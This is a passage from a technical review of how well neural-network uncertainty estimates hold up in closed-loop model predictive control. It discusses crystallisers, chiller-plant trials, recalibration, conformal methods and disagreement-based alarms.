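A further test used 24 smaller training sets of different sizes, with ten random versions of each. The plain network's violations did not fall as the data grew. Both other methods improved, with quantile regression slightly ahead. Unlike the Bayesian last layer's interval, however, the quantile interval does not widen systematically when the network extrapolates. The researchers therefore recommend the Bayesian last layer when data are scarce and quantile regression when data are plentiful and the process is variable.

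### A stirred crystalliser

An earlier study from the same group supports using the Bayesian last layer on smaller datasets. In *Robust nonlinear model predictive control of continuous crystallization* (2024), Johnson, Fiedler and Lucia simulated a cooled, stirred tank whose temperature had to stay above 320 K. Crystals grow larger at lower temperatures, so a controller that maximises crystal size operates at this limit. They trained ten plain networks and ten with a Bayesian last layer at each of ten dataset sizes from 100 to 1,000 points, and ran every controller for 300 steps from the same starting state.

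In total, 56 of the 100 runs with a plain network broke the limit at least once, compared with 10 of the 100 with a Bayesian last layer. With the plain network, the share of runs that broke the limit rose from 10% with 100 data points to 90% with 700. More data improves the model, which lets the optimiser plan closer to the limit, but the controller with the plain network keeps no safety margin.

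The margin explains only part of the reduction. Johnson and colleagues report that the Bayesian last layer's training method also produced more accurate models on average, and they call this the main reason for its advantage on small datasets. They did not test a Bayesian last layer while ignoring its spread, which would have separated the two effects.

Rare failures could also be large. At 600 points, only one of the ten runs with a Bayesian last layer broke the limit, but the average violation was 0.74 K. The plain network broke the limit in eight runs, with an average violation of 0.23 K. If the 0.74 K average covers all ten runs, the single bad run was more than 7 K too cold on average, despite the predicted spread.

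### Other Bayesian controllers and models

Some researchers claim probabilistic safety guarantees. In *Learning-based Adaptive-Scenario-Tree Model Predictive Control with Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Bao, Chan and colleagues train a BNN on the mismatch between plant and model and use it to generate scenarios as the controller runs. *A Learning- and Scenario-based MPC Design for Nonlinear Systems in LPV Framework* (2022) adds scenarios for the worst cases among a set of models drawn from the BNN. These worst cases miss any error that all the sampled models share. Bao and Mohammadpour Velni's meta-learned controller, described among the closed-loop simulations, has a similar safety certificate.

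Other groups study the model without a controller. Marsh, Chachuat and del Rio Chanona (2026), in *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling*, force a network's forecasts for two batch reactors to obey mass balances, and report better calibration than existing methods when data are limited. The mass balances might also help outside the range of the training data, as they do in hybrid models, but showing that would need a closed-loop test. *Retrainable physics-integrated neural differentiable modeling of sintering across material systems* (2026) warns that the spread of its five-member ensemble is not automatically a calibrated interval and can degrade when the data shift.

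### Cooling plants in real buildings

Buildings are the only setting where a search found a live trial of a neural ensemble that used the spread of its predictions to stay within limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial, which ran on two chiller plants that produce cold water for air conditioning. One served a university campus and the other a building with shops, flats and a clinic. DeepMind and Google collaborated on the work with Trane, a supplier of building management systems.

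The method differs from MPC in that it does not plan a sequence of moves. Every five minutes the controller samples about 100,000 possible combinations of 12 settings. For each, an ensemble forecasts the energy use over a fixed period and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained quantities will reach. The controller keeps a combination only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

for every constraint, where $u$ is the limit, $\sigma$ is the ensemble's standard deviation and $\alpha$ sets the size of the margin. It then normally picks the combination with the lowest energy forecast, after adding a penalty for spread. This is the same back-off as in MPC, applied to one decision at a time.

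The margin is likely to be too small unless $\alpha$ compensates, for two reasons. The networks are trained to minimise squared error and have no noise output, so $\sigma$ measures only the disagreement among them. Also, when 100,000 candidates are filtered, those whose constraint values the ensemble underestimates are the most likely to pass.

The trial lasted three months at each site. The ensemble controller and Trane's rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers discarded the two hours after each handover. The ensemble controller cut energy use by about 9% at the campus and 13% at the other site. It satisfied the constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Both controllers broke some limits that turned out to be too tight, and the team revised those limits with Trane.

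Luo and colleagues encountered the shift from recorded to closed-loop data. The rule-based controller was deterministic, and many of its settings never changed in the records. The networks learned to ignore the settings and predict from the state alone, so their test error was good but they could not show what a different setting would do. The researchers concluded that a model that forecasts accurately for the old controller's actions might not do so for the new one's. They therefore checked the model's predicted effects against what engineers expected, for example when a chiller's temperature setting moved by half a degree Fahrenheit. They also favoured training on data from days when the ensemble controller was running, and they retrained the networks daily.

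The energy savings are strong evidence that a neural ensemble can run a real plant. They do not show that the ensemble's spread was calibrated, because the results report energy use and constraints, not how often outcomes fell within the predicted range. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also describes the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout. It notes that the system handed control back to the rules when it found no safe action, which protects the plant whether or not the spread is calibrated.

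Other building studies use ensembles without testing the spread in this way. *Multi-zone HVAC Control with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses an ensemble meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, because large networks may extrapolate wrongly outside their training data. In *ReeM*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead use a weighted average of existing models from other buildings to forecast a new building more accurately. MPC reduced energy use in an on-site case study, but the controller did not use the disagreement between the models.

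The searches found no live trial in which a neural network's spread set the margins for a chemical reactor, crystalliser or treatment works, though one may exist. The slug-flow researchers plan to test their controller on a real crystalliser that is already running.

| Plant | Source of training data | Uncertainty method | Calibration checked on closed-loop data? | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
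| Wastewater reactor (simulated) | Six runs under an ordinary predictive controller | BNN; Gaussian process | Only on the old controller's runs | None reported for either; no count |
| Slug-flow crystalliser (simulated) | 50,000 points with random inputs | Quantile regression; Bayesian last layer | No | 8% and 32% of time steps in one run |
| Stirred crystalliser (simulated) | 100 to 1,000 points with random inputs | Bayesian last layer | No | 10 of 100 runs |
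| Two chiller plants (real) | Plant records, then the new controller's own data | Ensemble | None found | Rate comparable to the rule-based controller's |

### How typical these studies are

Karacelik's review suggests that the missing calibration checks are normal for the field. A database search for Bayesian methods together with MPC returned 172 publications in English, and adding neural networks to the search terms reduced this to 28. The review lists 21 applications, dated 1997 to 2022, of which eight concern power stations, turbines, ventilation, plasma or biotechnology.

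Not all of these studies use a neural network's uncertainty in control. The controllers for the plasma jet and the biotechnological process took their uncertainty estimates from Gaussian processes. Others used Bayesian methods only to regularise the training of an ordinary network. Only one study includes an industrial experiment, with a 2008 controller for a hydraulic turbine. Karacelik reports that it responded quickly and smoothly compared with a conventional controller, but does not report how accurate its uncertainty estimates were.

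Most of the studies Karacelik reviewed report that Bayesian methods made control smoother or more robust. But most did not test their models far outside the training region, and Karacelik concludes that the reliability of the methods is uncertain. The wastewater and slug-flow studies are better than average in this respect, since they at least publish calibration results on held-out data. The review is a single-author preprint with some inconsistencies, such as treating Monte Carlo dropout as variational inference in one section and counting a study that used it among the sampling methods in another. Its main finding still agrees with the newer studies in the table. Karacelik also expects more data to always give better results, which fits those studies less well because the plain networks in both crystallisers kept breaking their limits as the data grew.

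### What a violation rate can show

The violation rate can be low even when the reported spread is badly calibrated, most simply because the plant is not operating near its limit. In the back-off example, the stirred reactor exceeded 420 K far too often because the real standard deviation of its errors, 1.5 K, was three times the reported spread. If the controller instead tracks a target of 417 K, the limit is two real standard deviations away, and the reactor exceeds it only 2.3% of the time. That is below a 5% allowance, even though the reported spread is still a third of the real one.

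The violation rate is a poor test of calibration when disturbances are mild or the controller never leaves its training region. In both crystalliser studies, the controller could use only the input ranges that had generated the training data. This is sensible practice, but it removes much of the difficulty that a calibration test should include. Limiting each input separately can still allow unfamiliar combinations of inputs and states, but it keeps the network away from the worst extrapolation. The predicted spread can then be far too small outside the data without causing harm, so the violation rate does not reveal the error.

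Small samples are a further problem. If a controller finishes $n$ independent trials without a violation, the largest violation probability consistent with that at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

None of Johnson and colleagues' ten runs at 500 data points broke the limit, but the true share of failing runs could still have been as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence bound). Showing with the same confidence that a constraint holds 99% of the time takes about 300 independent time steps without a violation. Successive steps in a plant are far from independent, so an hour of one-minute readings from the reactor may contain only a few independent errors.

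Frequent violations do not necessarily mean that the predicted spread is too small, either. The forecast mean may be wrong, the optimiser may accept a violation of a soft limit, or the limit may be one that no controller can meet, as in the cooling trial. The violation rate also does not measure the size of the violations, which supported the opposite conclusion for the stirred crystalliser at some data sizes.

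Constraint violations are most informative about calibration when economic incentives keep the plant at the limit, as in both crystallisers. Even then, they test only one quantile, on one side of the forecast, in one part of the operating range.

### What plant data would add

Measuring coverage directly avoids most of these problems. The controller already computes a forecast and a spread at every step, and the outcome is known a few minutes later. If all three were stored, an engineer could calculate coverage at each horizon and in each operating condition, using every step rather than only the few that break a constraint. None of the controllers in the table comes with such a record.

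A simulation can supply this record too, but only for errors that its designers thought of. Pohlodek and colleagues chose the two growth equations whose difference their networks had to learn, and gave the networks exact measurements of both states. In the cooling plants, by contrast, mineral scale and dirt slowly reduced the chillers' performance, and cleaning restored it at once. Temperature sensors drifted, and recalibrating them shifted the readings abruptly. Engineers also changed the software that passed commands to the equipment several times during the trial. Sensor drift also makes the forecasts harder to check, because engineers compare them with readings rather than true temperatures.

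The alternating-day design of the cooling trial could be adapted to separate the controller's effect on coverage from the effects of weather, fouling and sensor drift. An engineer could run the same ensemble every day. The controller would act on its forecasts one day, and the next day the rules would run the plant while the forecasts were only recorded. Weather, fouling and sensor drift would be similar on neighbouring days, so a consistent difference in coverage between the two sets of days would come mainly from the controller's choices. Three months would give about 45 days of each kind, and the sample size would be the number of days, not the number of five-minute readings.

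## Trials of recalibration and monitoring

Engineers can correct a model's uncertainty estimates without changing the network. They usually compare the predicted probabilities with outcomes in held-out data and adjust the probabilities to match. The correction holds in closed loop only to the extent that the closed-loop data resemble the held-out data. The trials in this section differ mainly in where the held-out data come from and how similar they assume the closed-loop data to be.

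### Recalibration after every round

In 2019, Malik and colleagues put recalibration inside the control loop. Each round of their algorithm runs the planner, adds the new transitions to the old ones, and refits and recalibrates the model on separate parts of the combined data. To recalibrate, it fits a curve $R$ to the calibration part and replaces the model's cumulative distribution $F$ with $R(F)$.

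The curve works with levels. The level of a record is the probability that the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the model forecasts 413.8 K with a spread of 0.5 K and the sensors read 414.1 K, the level is 73%. A calibrated model would give 73% of all records a level of 73% or less. The share that actually falls at or below a level $p$ is

$$\hat P(p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[F_t(y_t) \le p\bigr]$$

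and $R$ is a sigmoid, or another increasing function, fitted to these shares.

Suppose the real errors have three times the reported spread. Only 71% of outcomes then fall below the stated 95% mark, so $R(0.95) = 0.71$. The true 95% mark lies 4.93 reported spreads above the mean, where the stated level is 99.99996%. One calibration record in twenty therefore has a stated level between 99.99996% and 100%. A smooth curve may fit this narrow range badly, and a back-off depends on that part of the curve.

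The curve is also the same for every state. It can correct a model that is three times too confident everywhere, but it averages over conditions where the overconfidence differs. The reactor model's 95% interval covered 95.0% of its records and 80.6% of closed-loop outcomes. Recalibrating on the records would leave that interval roughly unchanged, because its coverage there is already correct.

Repeating the rounds helps because each one adds data from the controller in use, but those data are pooled with data from all the earlier controllers. After ten rounds of equal length, a tenth of the calibration records come from the latest controller, and none come from the controller that will act on the newly corrected model.

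### Shop orders and simulated robots

Malik and colleagues tested the correction on a shop that orders perishable goods. The demand model was a Bayesian neural network based on dropout, fitted to sales of a supermarket chain's 100 best-selling items in Ecuador from January 2014 to May 2016. Each day a predictive controller compared 5,000 random five-day order plans and carried out the first day of the best one. It was set to minimize the number of units that spoiled plus the number that customers wanted but could not buy. The test covered June to August 2016.

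| | Recalibrated model | Uncorrected model | Fixed rule (1.5 × expected demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units wasted | 7,466 | 3,148 | 13,699 |
| Units short | 9,327 | 17,358 | 11,817 |
| Total cost | 16,793 | 20,506 | 25,516 |

By these figures the correction cut the cost by 18%, although the paper's text gives 14%. The uncorrected controller had ordered too little. If the problem is simplified to one day, and a wasted unit costs the same as a missing one, the best order is the median of the forecast, whatever its spread. Part of the gain may therefore come from moving the centre of the forecast, which a recalibration curve can also do.

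The shop is an easy case for studying closed-loop shift because the simulation replayed historical sales as demand, so the controller's orders could not change what the network had to predict. The plans also shared one demand forecast, so the optimiser had little chance to favour a plan because of a forecasting error.

The controller did affect the data in the second test, on three simulated control tasks. Malik and colleagues took an existing ensemble-based predictive controller, added a sigmoid correction for each state variable, and refitted the corrections on separate calibration data after every trial. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the corrected version came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 time steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. It did at least as well as the uncorrected ensemble on the other two tasks. However, the published curves plot the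 highest reward so far, so they can't show whether a corrected controller later got worse.

The study's only evidence on calibration itself is one plot of one-step forecasts for a cart balancing a pole. The corrected model had tighter intervals and smaller errors than the uncorrected model in the early trials, but later the two were almost the same. Here the correction narrowed intervals that had been too wide. The robot model that Singh audited needed wider intervals, as would an overconfident reactor model. The study gives no calibration score for the control tasks, on fresh closed-loop data or any other data.

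A third experiment tested recalibration in a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only for that option, so its choices determine its data. The program predicts rewards with a linear Bayesian model and picks the option with the highest upper confidence limit. Recalibration made no difference on two artificial datasets that fit the linear assumption. On four real datasets it raised the total reward, for example from 208 to 604 out of a possible 1,200 on census data. At steps where only the recalibrated program chose correctly, the program without recalibration overestimated the options it chose and underestimated the best ones, as the optimiser's curse would predict. But Malik and colleagues examined only those steps, and selecting them makes such a pattern more likely to appear.

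They also acknowledge that an uncalibrated model can still work well if it ranks actions correctly, so the higher rewards do not prove better calibration.

### Errors weighted by distance

A single curve gives every held-out error equal weight, but errors from nearby states should be more informative about the current state. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, build this idea into a predictive controller for a simulated car and quadcopter.

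They train one network to predict the next state and a second to predict the covariance of the first network's errors. This second output is a learned spread, and they expect its scale to be wrong. For a single variable, the method divides each held-out error by the spread at the planned state and gives the result the weight

$$w_i = \rho^{\,d_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between the held-out record and the planned state and input, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. The weighted quantile of these scaled errors becomes the multiplier for the spread. The controller uses the result to compute a tube around its planned path and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.

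The guarantee rests on a smoothness assumption. The total variation distance between the error distributions at two points may grow by at most $\epsilon$ per unit of distance. Coverage can then fall short of its target by at most

$$\sum_i \tilde w_i \cdot 2\epsilon d_i$$

where the $\tilde w_i$ are the weights after normalisation. If $\epsilon$ were 0.02 per kelvin and the nearest records all lay 4 K from the planned temperature, a 95% interval would be guaranteed only 79% coverage.

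The assumption suits a noisy plant better than the deterministic systems in the experiments. A deterministic system has exactly one error at a given state and input. Two unequal errors have a total variation distance of 1 however close the states are, so no finite $\epsilon$ satisfies the condition if read literally. The experiments also switch on extra forces abruptly at the edge of the training region. The method may still work in such cases, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

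The weighting was mild. For the car, $\rho$ was 0.97, so a record's weight halves only after a distance of about 23. If the distances are in the raw units of the states and inputs, the two most distant points in the car's basic training range are about 37 apart, and a record that far away still keeps about a third of its full weight. Most of the adjustment to local conditions must then come from the learned covariance. A smaller $\rho$ would concentrate the weight on closer records but reduce the total, and with a target of 99.33% for each forecast step, the interval becomes infinite once the weights add up to less than about 149.

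When the car drove within its training region, the measured one-step coverage exceeded the 99.33% target. Unlike in most of the other studies, coverage was measured on states that the controller itself had visited. But the result shows only that the correction holds where calibration data are plentiful, and a fixed-size interval achieved the same there.

In a harder test, the training data came from strips 6 to 12 m on either side of a centre line, but the car had to drive within 5 m of the line, where an unmodelled force steered it towards an obstacle. The errors at first lay outside the predicted region, then moved inside as the controller added its own transitions to the calibration set. Srinivasan and colleagues show this in a plot but do not report a coverage rate.

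The recovery was faster with 2,250 initial records than with 4,250. With equal weights, about 0.67% of the errors lie above the threshold, or 15 records in the smaller set and 28 in the larger. Roughly that many large new errors must arrive before they determine the threshold. A large set of irrelevant records therefore delays the correction, and the interval is too small until then.

The controller avoided obstacles more often than one without margins. In ten runs on a car with altered friction, it had no failures, while the controller without margins had two and the one with a fixed-size interval had one. On the quadcopter, it succeeded in eight runs of ten, and the controller without margins succeeded in four. These differences could be due to chance. A two-sided Fisher test on the quadcopter results gives a p-value of about 0.17.

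The safety guarantee also weakens with every new plan, because the allowed failure probabilities add up. At 0.67% per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe reaches zero after 150 steps even with no shift, which is two and a half hours for a reactor that replans every minute.

In one experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues changed the controller's route instead of its interval. They added a penalty on distance from the calibration data, and the car took a longer path through familiar states. Its average prediction error fell by a factor of about eight. The penalty reduces the distribution shift directly by making the closed-loop distribution resemble the recorded data. It would reduce production on a plant whose most profitable operating point lies outside that data.

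### Corrections chosen by what the robot sees

Distance in state space is a poor guide if the same position and speed can be safe on one day and dangerous on another. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, sort errors by what a robot's camera shows. Their simulated robot moves over normal and slippery ground. Its motion model, which is linear with Gaussian uncertainty, is correct on normal ground but wrong on slippery ground, where the robot accelerates 1.3 times as fast.

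A neural network compresses each camera view into a few numbers. A decision tree uses these numbers, the robot's velocity and its planned acceleration to divide the calibration data into groups with similar errors. Each group gets its own multiplier for the covariance. The guarantee requires the calibration transitions and the new ones to be exchangeable. In practice, ice must look alike and be equally slippery wherever the robot meets it, and the calibration data must already include some ice. The calibration data came only from maps other than the one under test.

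The table gives the coverage of a nominal 90% region, as the range across maps:

| Correction | Normal ground, four flat maps | Slippery ground, four flat maps | Normal ground, three simulated roads | Slippery ground, three simulated roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% | 90% | 57% |
| One multiplier, data from the same map | 100% | 62–72% | 99–100% | 86–93% |
| Multipliers by camera view, data from other maps | 91% | 91–94% | 90–92% | 90–91% |

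On the flat maps, the single multiplier made the regions for normal ground 40 to 53 times larger than necessary, while those for slippery ground were too small. When Marques and Berenson removed the camera information and sorted errors by velocity and acceleration alone, coverage on slippery ground stayed near 90%, but the regions on normal ground grew to about 60 times the necessary size.

These are good results for an unfamiliar map, but the researchers measured coverage on a regular grid of positions, velocities and accelerations, not on states that the controller visited. The calibration data came from a similar grid, with 176,000 to 242,000 transitions for each flat map under test. Such a grid includes most of the actions the controller could choose. By contrast, plant records usually come from one narrow operating policy, and trying every valve setting at every temperature would be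 slow and dangerous.

The planner completed all 30 runs on each of the four flat maps without a collision, while the uncorrected model succeeded in at most a third of its runs on any map. Marques and Berenson claim a guarantee only for the first step of each plan, because later steps use predicted camera views. They also report that some settings of the network and the tree give groups with too little coverage.

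A process engineer could use the same idea without a camera, sorting the errors by feed assay or by the time since someone last cleaned the cooling surfaces. The correction requires records that include the relevant variable.

### Intervals widened for a new policy

Wang and colleagues allow for the controller's effect in advance by widening the intervals separately in each region, as described earlier. They assume that the error distribution varies smoothly inside a region, changing by at most $L_R$ per unit of distance. Since the allowed miss rate was 15%, $L_R$ times the region's diameter had to stay below 0.15.

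In the simulation, a car drives along a 50 m road with pedestrians near a crosswalk. A recurrent network, trained on 200,000 examples and calibrated on another 200,000, predicts where each pedestrian will go given the car's planned speeds. Pedestrians react to the car, so they behave differently under a new driving policy.

For one-step forecasts over a crossing, Wang and colleagues report 85% coverage, exactly the target. A crossing takes roughly 40 to 70 control steps at the average speeds they report, and errors in successive steps are correlated, so this is a small sample. The effect on collisions is clearer. With $L_R$ set to zero, which gives ordinary calibration without widening, about 3.5% of runs ended in a collision. Raising $L_R$ lowered the rate to 0.3%.

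Larger regions also led to more collisions. They mixed the few large errors from fast driving with many harmless errors from slow driving, which made the interval for fast driving too narrow. A single recalibration curve for all states would have the same problem.

The experiment tests the allowance for shift fairly directly, because the controller changes the data and the network must predict the change. However, the car's own motion follows known equations, so the network predicts other agents rather than the plant. The method also needs a value for $L_R$. Wang and colleagues suggest estimating it from operating data or deriving it from physical limits, and they concede that it can be very large where a pedestrian switches abruptly from waiting to crossing. A reactor near runaway could have a similarly sharp boundary, and the required regions would then be too small to contain enough records.

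### Bounds on errors and bounds on states

How well a calibrated bound holds under a new controller also depends on what the engineer calibrates. The engineer can state a range that contained the temperature in 95% of recorded runs, or calibrate a bound on the error in the model's temperature forecast. The first range depends on how the old controller ran the system, so if the new controller runs hotter, the temperature will leave that range even if the model is perfect.

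Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, compare the two options on simulated systems. They fit a linear model to recorded trajectories and forecast each calibration trajectory from its starting state and its actual inputs. They score each trajectory by its largest forecast error, with the error at each step scaled by the typical error at that step. They then compute every state the model could reach with the permitted inputs and add a margin based on the calibrated score.

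For a plant with next state $f(x,u)$ plus noise $w$, and a model $f_\theta$, the forecast error grows from step to step as

$$e_{k+1} = \bigl[f_\theta(x_k,u_k) - f_\theta(\hat x_k,u_k)\bigr] + \bigl[f(x_k,u_k) - f_\theta(x_k,u_k)\bigr] + w_k$$

where $\hat x_k$ is the forecast state. The first bracket carries the old error forward, and the second is the model's error at the state and input that occur. In a linear system, the first bracket depends only on the old error, so a new controller can change the forecast error only through the second bracket. If the model is nearly right wherever the controller goes, the calibrated margin remains valid.

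Huang and colleagues tested a five-dimensional linear system and a two-dimensional nonlinear one, for which they fitted local linear models. When the starting states and the controller changed, the margin built on forecast errors kept average coverage above 99%, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage.

This is encouraging for designers who calibrate forecast errors, as most do, but neither system used a neural network. A simplified reactor shows how much the second bracket can matter. Suppose 80% of each deviation survives to the next minute, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 K, and the model misjudges the coolant's effect by 0.005 K per minute for each percentage point of valve opening. The noise alone gives a long-run error of 0.5 K. Holding the valve 10 points from its usual setting adds a constant error of 0.25 K, and holding it 40 points away adds 1.0 K. An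 optimiser that pushes the valve to its limits can therefore turn a minor modelling error into the main source of error. For a network outside its training data, the second bracket can be much larger.

Huang and colleagues also give the number of calibration trajectories an engineer needs. The ordinary conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so any one set can give less coverage than the target. With 100 trajectories and a 95% target, this happens about 44% of the time. To be 95% confident of at least 95% coverage, an engineer needs at least 59 independent trajectories, however long each one is. The robot model in Singh's audit came with ten episodes, well below that minimum.

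### Learning from the misses

A controller can also adjust its margin from its own misses as it runs. Adaptive conformal prediction works this way, and Wang and colleagues used a version of it as a comparison. A simple rule of this type sets the margin to $q_t$ reported spreads and updates it after every outcome:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(m_t - \varepsilon)$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the temperature exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not, $\varepsilon$ is the allowed miss rate, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

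$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t = \varepsilon + \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta T}$$

As long as $q$ stays within bounds, the last term vanishes over time and the miss rate approaches $\varepsilon$. The argument requires no assumptions about the data, so it holds under any controller. Like Preciado's definition of calibration, it relies on the closed-loop distribution.

The rule's drawback is that it raises the margin only after a miss. For a reactor model that is three times too confident, with an allowed miss rate of 5% and $\eta = 0.5$, the margin starts at 1.645 spreads but should be 4.93. Each miss raises it by 0.475 and each success lowers it by 0.025, so the temperature must exceed the margin at least seven times before the margin is large enough. An hour without a miss then lowers the margin by 1.5 spreads, so the next approach to the temperature limit begins with too little room. The long-run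 miss rate would be correct, but the misses would cluster in the most dangerous conditions.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar lag. The adaptive method's intervals did not change during the first ten steps of a crossing and responded slowly afterwards. With the simpler of two car models, the adaptive controller succeeded in 93% to 97% of runs, and the controller with widened intervals in at least 99.5%. With the more realistic model, both succeeded in every run. The adaptive method was designed for convex problems, and Wang and colleagues had to run it with a general-purpose solver, which may explain part of the difference.

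### Disagreement as an alarm

All these corrections try to get the size of the spread right, which an alarm does not require. The designer computes the ensemble's disagreement on held-out records, sets a threshold that only 5% of them exceed, and has the system switch to a simple, cautious fallback whenever disagreement in operation exceeds it. On the reactor, the fallback might be full cooling.

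Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2025) combine a neural-network ensemble with conformal prediction in SODA-MPC, a method they present in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*. Srinivasan and colleagues describe it as a controller that triggers a safe fallback policy when conditions are unlike the training data.

Scale doesn't matter for such an alarm. If every spread is three times too small, the threshold is too, and the alarm sounds at the same moments. The same is true after any transformation that keeps the order of the spreads. The alarm needs unfamiliar, badly predicted states to have a larger spread than familiar ones. Disagreement has often done better on ranking than on scale, as in the oil-spill simulations and Singh's robot model, so it suits an alarm better than a back-off.

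The 5% limit on false alarms holds only for data like the held-out records. If running near the limit makes up 10% of those records and causes all the alarms, then half of the near-limit records exceed the threshold. A controller that spends 80% of its time near the limit would trigger the fallback 40% of the time. The plant would be safe, but the optimising controller would have little chance to improve production. Raising the threshold restores production but delays the warning.

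The calibration does not limit missed alarms, because the held-out records contain no examples of the conditions the alarm should catch. In the earlier extrapolation example, an alarm threshold of 0.3 K a minute on the spread in the heating rate would trip at 418 K with ReLU members. With tanh members, whose spread does not grow, the same alarm would not trip at 420 K, even though the forecast was wrong by 25 times the spread. The ranking can also disappear when a controller chooses unusual inputs, as it did for one of the models Vakalis tested.

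The fallback must be able to bring the plant back to safety from its state when the alarm sounds. In the same example, the reaction at 420 K heats the tank by about 15 K a minute, so a controller that checks its ensemble once a minute might respond too late. The designer would have to set the threshold so that the alarm sounds while full cooling still works, and this requires a reliable model of the fallback, though not necessarily of the whole plant. The chiller plants in the cooling trial had more leeway because the existing rules could take over whenever the ensemble found no safe action.

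An alarm on total disagreement also shares a weakness with the disagreement penalty that Wang tested, because it ignores which predictions matter for control. The ensemble members may differ widely about the concentration in a reactor while agreeing that the temperature will stay far below its limit, and the alarm would then stop production for no benefit. Comparing the spread in the temperature forecast with the remaining distance to 420 K would avoid this, but the designer would again need the right scale for the comparison.
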